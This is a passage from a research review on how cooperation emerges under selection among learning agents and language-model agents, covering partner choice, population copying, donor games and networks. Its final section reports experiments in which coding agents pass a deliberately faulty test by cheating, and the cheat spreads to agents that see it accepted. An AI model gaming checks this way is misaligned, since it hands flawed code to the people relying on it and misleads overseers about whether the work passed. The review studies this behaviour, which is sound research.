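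This appears to conflict with the finding that dense networks lead to defection, but the encounters differed in length. In the simulations of McAvoy and colleagues, each encounter was a repeated game of about 10,000 rounds, so changing partners between encounters didn't shorten the relationship. In the network experiment, agents could change partners after a single round. Mixing the population seems harmful when it interrupts relationships, but can be useful when it exposes agents to a wider range of partners.

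Cooperation depended on the initial variety among agents. If every agent had started by always defecting, none could have gained by changing, and no amount of mixing would have helped. Small groups also did not reliably reach full cooperation. Typical PBT populations of 10 to 80 agents may therefore be too small to contain enough reciprocators by chance, particularly if they all start from the same pretrained network.

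### Letting agents choose partners

Agents can also punish defection by avoiding defectors. *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) is an early demonstration, in which selfish Q-learners saw everyone's last action and chose whom to play. The agents first learned to defect, then to pick out cooperators and exploit them. The cooperators learned to retaliate, and after about 15,000 episodes most agents cooperated, using something like tit-for-tat. With randomly assigned partners, the agents learned only to defect.

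Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, worked out when cooperating raises an agent's payoff under this kind of selection. Each learner cooperates with some probability, regardless of what its partner does, and adjusts that probability by gradient to increase its own payoff. In one version, two agents stay together only if both cooperated, and otherwise the learner gets a random new partner.

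The calculation is short for an episode of two rounds. Let μ be the average probability of cooperating in the population, and y the first partner's. If the learner defects, it gets a new partner, who cooperates with probability μ on average. If it cooperates, it keeps its partner with probability y and otherwise gets a new one. Its second partner therefore cooperates with an average probability of

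E[y² + (1 − y)μ] = μ + Var(y)

Cooperating in the first round thus raises the expected benefit in the second by b·Var(y). Since cooperating costs c in each round, the learner's overall incentive is

b·Var(y) − 2c

The variance of a probability can't exceed 1/4, so with two rounds b must be more than eight times c. (The paper gives a looser bound of four.) In the earlier example, with half the agents cooperating at 0.8 and half at 0.4, the variance is only 0.04, so b would have to be more than 50 times c. Longer episodes make the requirement easier to meet, since an agent has more time to benefit from a good partner.

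The opposite rule, under which agents stay together only when both have defected, gives the same result over two rounds. A defector tends to get stuck with another defector, while a cooperator always moves on to a new partner. Always staying and always switching both lead to defection, because neither makes an agent's future partners depend on its present behaviour.

Russell and colleagues tested the theory on 1,000 simulated agents with a benefit 30 times the cost. The initial variance in the main test was 0.05, below the 0.067 that the two-round formula requires, but a group of cooperators still formed alongside a group of defectors. Chance differences in what the agents learned had probably increased the variance. In another test, all the agents began with the same policy, and cooperation emerged only when the learning rate was high enough to make their policies diverge.

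Giving agents more information about their partners doesn't always increase cooperation. Son and colleagues also let their 32 agents choose partners, and in some runs told each agent which individual it was playing. When agents could see only one past action, adding the partner's identity cut mutual cooperation to below 30%. With five or ten past actions, mutual cooperation exceeded 50% and didn't clearly differ between runs with and without identities.

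The researchers think identities made learning easier for defectors than for cooperators. Few agents choose to play with a defector, so it can concentrate on exploiting one victim. A cooperator attracts many partners and has to learn separately which of them to punish. A longer record reduces the problem because the agent can respond to its partners' behaviour instead of their identities.

### The same policy in a new neighbourhood

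In the spatial theory, a copy of a cooperator cooperates wherever it is placed, but a copy of a responsive policy may act quite differently from its parent even though it has the same weights. Tit-for-tat, for example, always cooperates with copies of itself but acts almost exactly like a defector among defectors.

The Price equation counts this as part of the second term, even if no learning takes place. Suppose two equally common policies cooperate at rates of 0.8 and 0.4, but this time the more cooperative one leaves 1.2 copies and the other 0.8. Selection alone would raise the average from 0.60 to 0.64. But if the extra copies of the cooperative policy land among defectors and cooperate at a rate of only 0.3, the average falls to 0.59, even though the cooperative policy has become more common. A researcher who saw only the falling average might wrongly conclude that selection had favoured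 defectors.

In experiments with frozen policies, Zhang and Zhao found some evidence that behaviour depends on partners in this way. They combined the movement policies that defectors had learned with cooperators trained under different conditions. The same defector policies weakened clustering with some cooperators and strengthened it with others. PBT researchers could use the same method to test copies of a policy with different neighbours before drawing conclusions about what selection favours.

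Copying can also leave other agents with outdated information. An agent that has learned to defect against agent 13 may keep defecting after a cooperator's copy takes over that position. Even tit-for-tat can be affected if the system keeps the previous occupant's record. A neighbour that remembers a defection will defect in the first round, while the new copy cooperates. Each then repeats the other's last move, so they take turns exploiting each other and, with b = 3 and c = 1, average 1 per round instead of 2. Clearing the record when an agent is replaced would prevent this alternation.

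### When everyone is nearly a clone

Strong selection can turn a population into near-copies of one agent within a few rounds. Suppose a PBT system with 32 agents replaces the worst six each round, and one agent and its copies always score highest. Their number grows from 1 to 2, 4, 8, 14, 20, 26 and finally 32 in seven rounds. If agents on a ring could copy only their immediate neighbours, this would take at least 16 rounds. Local copying therefore preserves variety for longer, in addition to any effect it has on which agents interact.

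Once the agents are nearly identical, selection has little effect on average cooperation. If half cooperate with probability 0.61 and half with probability 0.59, the variance is 0.0001. With the same slope as before, selection lowers the average by only 0.0001 per round. Truncation can have a larger effect because it selects by rank. But even if the two policies still leave 1.2 and 0.8 copies, the average changes by 0.002. Learning that shifts every agent's probability of cooperating by 0.05 changes the average 25 times as much. Noise in the scores weakens selection further.

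Similarity between agents isn't enough for selection to favour cooperation. In a population of near-clones with random partners, an agent that cooperates slightly more than the rest is no more likely than any other agent to meet partners that do the same. The cloned robots in the experiments on relatedness did cooperate, but their groups differed from one another, so a more cooperative group could leave more descendants. Selfish learning doesn't solve the problem either, because each agent treats its partner's behaviour as fixed even though the partner is almost a copy of itself.

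Partner selection can fail for a related reason. In Russell and colleagues' analysis, an agent benefits from cooperating only if potential partners differ enough in how much they cooperate. When they are all alike, switching partners changes nothing, and the incentive to cooperate becomes −2c. Frequent copying across the whole population could therefore remove the reason to cooperate even when agents can avoid defectors, unless learning quickly makes the copies diverge again.

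The outcome also depends on which cooperators take over. When everyone cooperates, tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation earn the same, so either could spread through the population by chance. McAvoy and colleagues note that two gradient learners will keep cooperating if they both start with tit-for-tat, but will learn to defect if they both start with unconditional cooperation. A developer could tell the two kinds apart before copying them by having each play a few rounds against a defector.

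## Selection among language-model agents

Developers can apply selection to language models without changing any weights. Agents that share one set of weights can still behave differently if they receive different prompts (the text a model receives before acting). Text then passes between them, such as instructions, advice or a record of what another agent did. In experiments of this kind, cooperation has grown in some populations and almost vanished in others.

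### Inheritance by text

In PBT, a copy has exactly its parent's weights. A language-model agent that reads advice from six successful agents has six parents, and it may follow only some of the advice. The underlying model stays the same, so if it tends to be generous under almost any prompt, selection among prompts can't easily remove that tendency.

Mutation also differs because a language model usually rewrites the text and may bias it in one direction, for example towards longer or more generous instructions. In the Price equation, this bias belongs to the second term, together with learning. Suppose agents give away 50% of their resources on average, the half that survives gives 51%, and the newcomers that replace the other half give 55% after reading the survivors' advice. The average rises to 53%, but selection accounts for only one of the three percentage points.

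### A donor game with reputations

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, December 2024) tested whether cooperation could develop under selection. Twelve agents running the same model each wrote a strategy and then played 12 rounds in random pairs. In each pair, a donor decided how much of its resources to give up, and the recipient got twice that amount. No pair met twice, so agents couldn't repay particular partners. The six agents with the most resources then survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores before writing their own strategies.

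The researchers ran this for ten generations, five times per model.

| Model | Average final resources over ten generations | Change in donations per generation, best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Rose clearly in three of five runs | +4.35% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Rose in several runs, then crashed | +1.23% |
| GPT-4o | Fell slightly in all five runs | −1.65% |

These are 2024 models, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones. But the selection rule was the same each time. When partners are random and each agent is compared with the whole population, selection should favour agents that never give over agents that always give, yet cooperation grew in some runs.

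One reason is that donors could see how recipients had behaved. Each donor learned what share of its resources the recipient had given away in the previous round, how generous that beneficiary had been in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds. An agent that gave little could therefore expect less from its next donor. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity, because the reward for helping comes from a third party. In the simplest version, agents help anyone with a good enough record, and this strategy resists defectors if

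qb > c

where q is the probability that a donor knows the recipient's record. When gifts double in value, q has to be above one half. It plays the same part here as relatedness does in Hamilton's rule, and the condition likewise doesn't depend on where copies land.

Like tit-for-tat, a strategy that judges donors only by whether they helped can lose ground by chance to unconditional cooperators, which then let defectors spread again. More stable strategies excuse a donor for refusing to help someone with a bad record, but this requires knowing whom the donor refused. When Vallinder and Hughes shortened the visible history to one round, cooperation increased less among the Claude agents, and the small increase among the Gemini agents disappeared.

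The strategies also have to use this information well. In the best Claude run, the more generous agents survived in six generations, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run. In a second version, donors could punish recipients by spending resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's. Claude agents punished in 0.06% of encounters and ended up richer than without the option, while Gemini agents punished in 14% and ended up much poorer.

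The models' own tendencies probably also mattered. In the three successful Claude runs, the first generation gave away between 50% and 54% of its resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suggest there may be a threshold of initial generosity, although five runs are too few to establish one. In the best Claude run, newcomers were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while GPT-4o newcomers were often less generous. Some of the rise and fall in cooperation may therefore have come from newcomers rewriting that advice rather than from selection. The experiment had no control to separate the two.

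### Selection without interaction

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues pointed out this gap in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (October 2026) and included such a control in their own experiment. Twenty agents, all running Claude Sonnet 4.6 with different prompts, answered one arithmetic problem per round for 25 rounds. Each began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote.

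Agents whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. A new agent replaced each of them, using a rewritten version of the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors. Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts had access to the payment rules. The initial pressure was about equal in the two markets. An average agent lost about 215 units per round in the first and 209 in the second, enough to bankrupt it in five rounds.

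In the neutral condition, no agent earned or paid anything. The system removed two random agents each round and rewrote the prompts of random parents, so any consistent change had to come from the rewriting.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers cost money | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Tokens cost money | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
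| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

The rise in accuracy in the neutral condition, which had no selection, wasn't statistically significant over ten runs, but it is large enough to change how we should read the other two results. In the first market, accuracy rose by 57 points, about twice as much as in the neutral condition. In the second, accuracy fell by 27 points but ended 57 points below the neutral condition, so a before-and-after comparison probably understates the effect of selection. Final accuracy in both markets differed significantly from the neutral condition.

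The token market favoured prompts such as "You are a silent calculator", which made answers use fewer tokens. It didn't reward wrong answers, but the model makes more mistakes when it doesn't write out its working. Selection also removed variety quickly. In eight of the ten token-market runs, every final agent descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition.

No agent's answer affects another agent's income here, so this isn't a cooperation game and can't show whether copying from the whole population destroys cooperation. It does show that selection can change behaviour that nobody is rewarding or penalising. Reciprocity might be vulnerable to this. An agent that thinks about its partner's record before each decision uses more tokens than one that always defects, so selecting for low token use could remove reciprocators even where reciprocity earns more.

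### Copying better-paid users

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a closer test of whole-population copying. It simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant built on one of three models and instructed to be either collective or selfish. The models wrote strategies in advance and translated them into code. After playing in random groups, each user compared payoffs with one random other user and could switch to that user's model and attitude. Users copied 50% of the time when payoffs were equal and only 73% of the time when the payoff difference was as large as possible, so selection was much weaker than truncation.

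Users copied an assistant's attitude but not its exact strategy. A user who switched got a strategy picked at random from those the model had written for that attitude. Selection could therefore favour selfish assistants in general, but it couldn't spread one especially good strategy.

The researchers ran 2,000 generations of three games. In the public goods game, contributions double. In the collective risk game, at least half the group must contribute to prevent a disaster. In the common resource game, heavy harvesting depletes a shared stock. Welfare in the table is total payoff, scaled from the worst possible outcome (0%) to the best (100%).

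| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection, since a random group of four is more likely than a larger one to consist entirely of collective assistants. That can't be the whole explanation, because random grouping alone doesn't create assortment.

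The strategies could also respond to how many players had cooperated in the previous round, and one player's choice affects that number much more in a group of four. Contributors also lose less in small groups, because they get back half of their contribution in a group of four but only about 3% in a group of 64. The assistants were anonymous, so they couldn't use individual reputations as the donor-game agents had.

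### Language models on fixed networks

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 put language models on networks to test whether having the same few neighbours makes the models themselves more cooperative. Most of the experiments include no copying of strategies.

*Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* (Han, Battu and colleagues, 2025) repeated, with language models, an earlier experiment in which people on a ring kept cooperating if the benefit-to-cost ratio exceeded the number of neighbours. GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time under all conditions. GPT-4 responded more to the ratio and the number of neighbours, but in a direct comparison it cooperated more with random partners than with fixed ones. Defectors earned more than cooperators in every condition, even where the ratio was favourable, so copying the highest earners would probably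 have spread defection. Both models are now old, and the prompts asked them to imitate people, not to maximise their earnings.

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) used a newer model, Llama 4, and two much larger networks. One was a grid of 625 agents with four neighbours each, and the other had 604 agents with 2 to 16 neighbours each. The researchers compared fixed links with links reshuffled every round. The table shows how often the agents cooperated, alongside results from people who had played the same game.

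| Network | Llama 4, fixed | Llama 4, reshuffled | People, fixed | People, reshuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 29.1% | 23.8% | 36.8% | 29.2% |
| Uneven network | 31.4% | 36.1% | 40.5% | 32.2% |

People cooperated more with fixed neighbours on both networks, but Llama 4 did so only on the grid. The differences for Llama 4 were also smaller and may not be reliable, since the paper appears to report one simulation per condition.

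The best evidence that network structure helps cooperation comes from *NetworkGames* (Qiu, 2025). Fifty agents, each running a small Llama model and prompted with different personalities, played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. After 20 rounds, both players had cooperated in 48% of games on a regular network, where everyone had four neighbours, and in 37% on a heavily rewired one. Qiu argues that regular networks contain tight clusters that protect cooperators. But Qiu measured less clustering in the regular network than in any of the others, so something else must explain the difference.

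Hiding neighbours' general behaviour from the agents had a larger effect, reducing cooperation from about 45% to 25%. Removing the history between the two players made almost no difference, so these agents seem to have been following local norms more than reciprocating.

Fardnia, Seyedin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI*, found the opposite pattern among eight agents that could add and drop links. In groups that mixed four models, agents cooperated 76% of the time when they started on a random network and 66% when they started on a more clustered one. But agents began with an average of 2.5 neighbours on the random network and 6.25, out of a possible seven, on the clustered one. The clustered network was therefore almost well-mixed, and the result may only show that having fewer neighbours helps cooperation.

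*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies* is the experiment closest to the evolutionary models. In it, 50 GPT-4o agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma on several kinds of network, and their prompts replicated and mutated over 100 generations. Cooperation lasted on every network and was highest on those with a few hubs. It fluctuated widely when all agents were connected to each other or to a single hub. More cooperative agents tended to be fitter, except on those two networks. This fits the idea that local structure gives cooperators an advantage, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of how far prompts can spread, because changing the network also changes who plays whom.

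### Copying a neighbour's cheat

In these evolutionary models, local copying protects cooperators because agents copy high earners, and cooperators in clusters earn more. Language-model agents may instead copy whatever they see others do, especially if it seems to have been acceptable.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) reports 17 experiments on reward hacking, which means passing a check by exploiting its flaws. Agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. They were instructed not to write code just to satisfy the tests and to report impossible tasks. Cheating harms whoever relies on the code but takes nothing from other agents, so this isn't a social dilemma between them.

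Most experiments used the model gpt-5.6-luna, which cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat labelled as accepted, compared with 4% of agents that saw only honest work. In another experiment, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. When an AI reviewer judged the cheats, it rejected nearly all of them, but 34% of agents that saw a cheat still cheated. Approval therefore explains much of the copying, but seeing a method that works also contributes.

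Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents with six neighbours each. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round and 64 always submitted honest code. The remaining 191 agents could see what their neighbours had submitted in the previous round, without labels. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On one problem, where no agent gave warnings, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On a second problem, none of the 191 agents cheated.

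The planted cheater can't have caused most of the early cheating, because about 21 of the 191 agents (11%) cheated and only six had the cheater as a neighbour. Seeing honest teammates fail may have been a cause. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated when they saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none did when the record was empty.

Clustering therefore does not protect honest agents here, because honest code fails the test however many neighbours are honest. Seeing those failures may even encourage agents to cheat. Clustering may still slow the spread of a cheat by limiting how many new agents each cheater reaches. Cheating was less common on clustered networks than on randomly linked ones (26% against 34%), but the experiment was too small to detect a difference of this size reliably.

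Honest agents could also influence their neighbours by warning them about the faulty test. When they did, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. Warnings were much less effective after a cheat had been accepted. In one team experiment, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning when the record labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when there was no label.

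The choice of model could matter more than any of this. In all 84 cases where Claude Opus 5.5 saw a cheat being accepted, it reported the faulty test.

The habit lasted only while the conversation containing the accepted cheat remained in the agent's context. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure fell to 39%. Vaid leaves open whether a cheat would last longer if it entered a shared memory or the data used to train later models. If training did write the habit into the weights, every copy of the model would have it, wherever it was placed.
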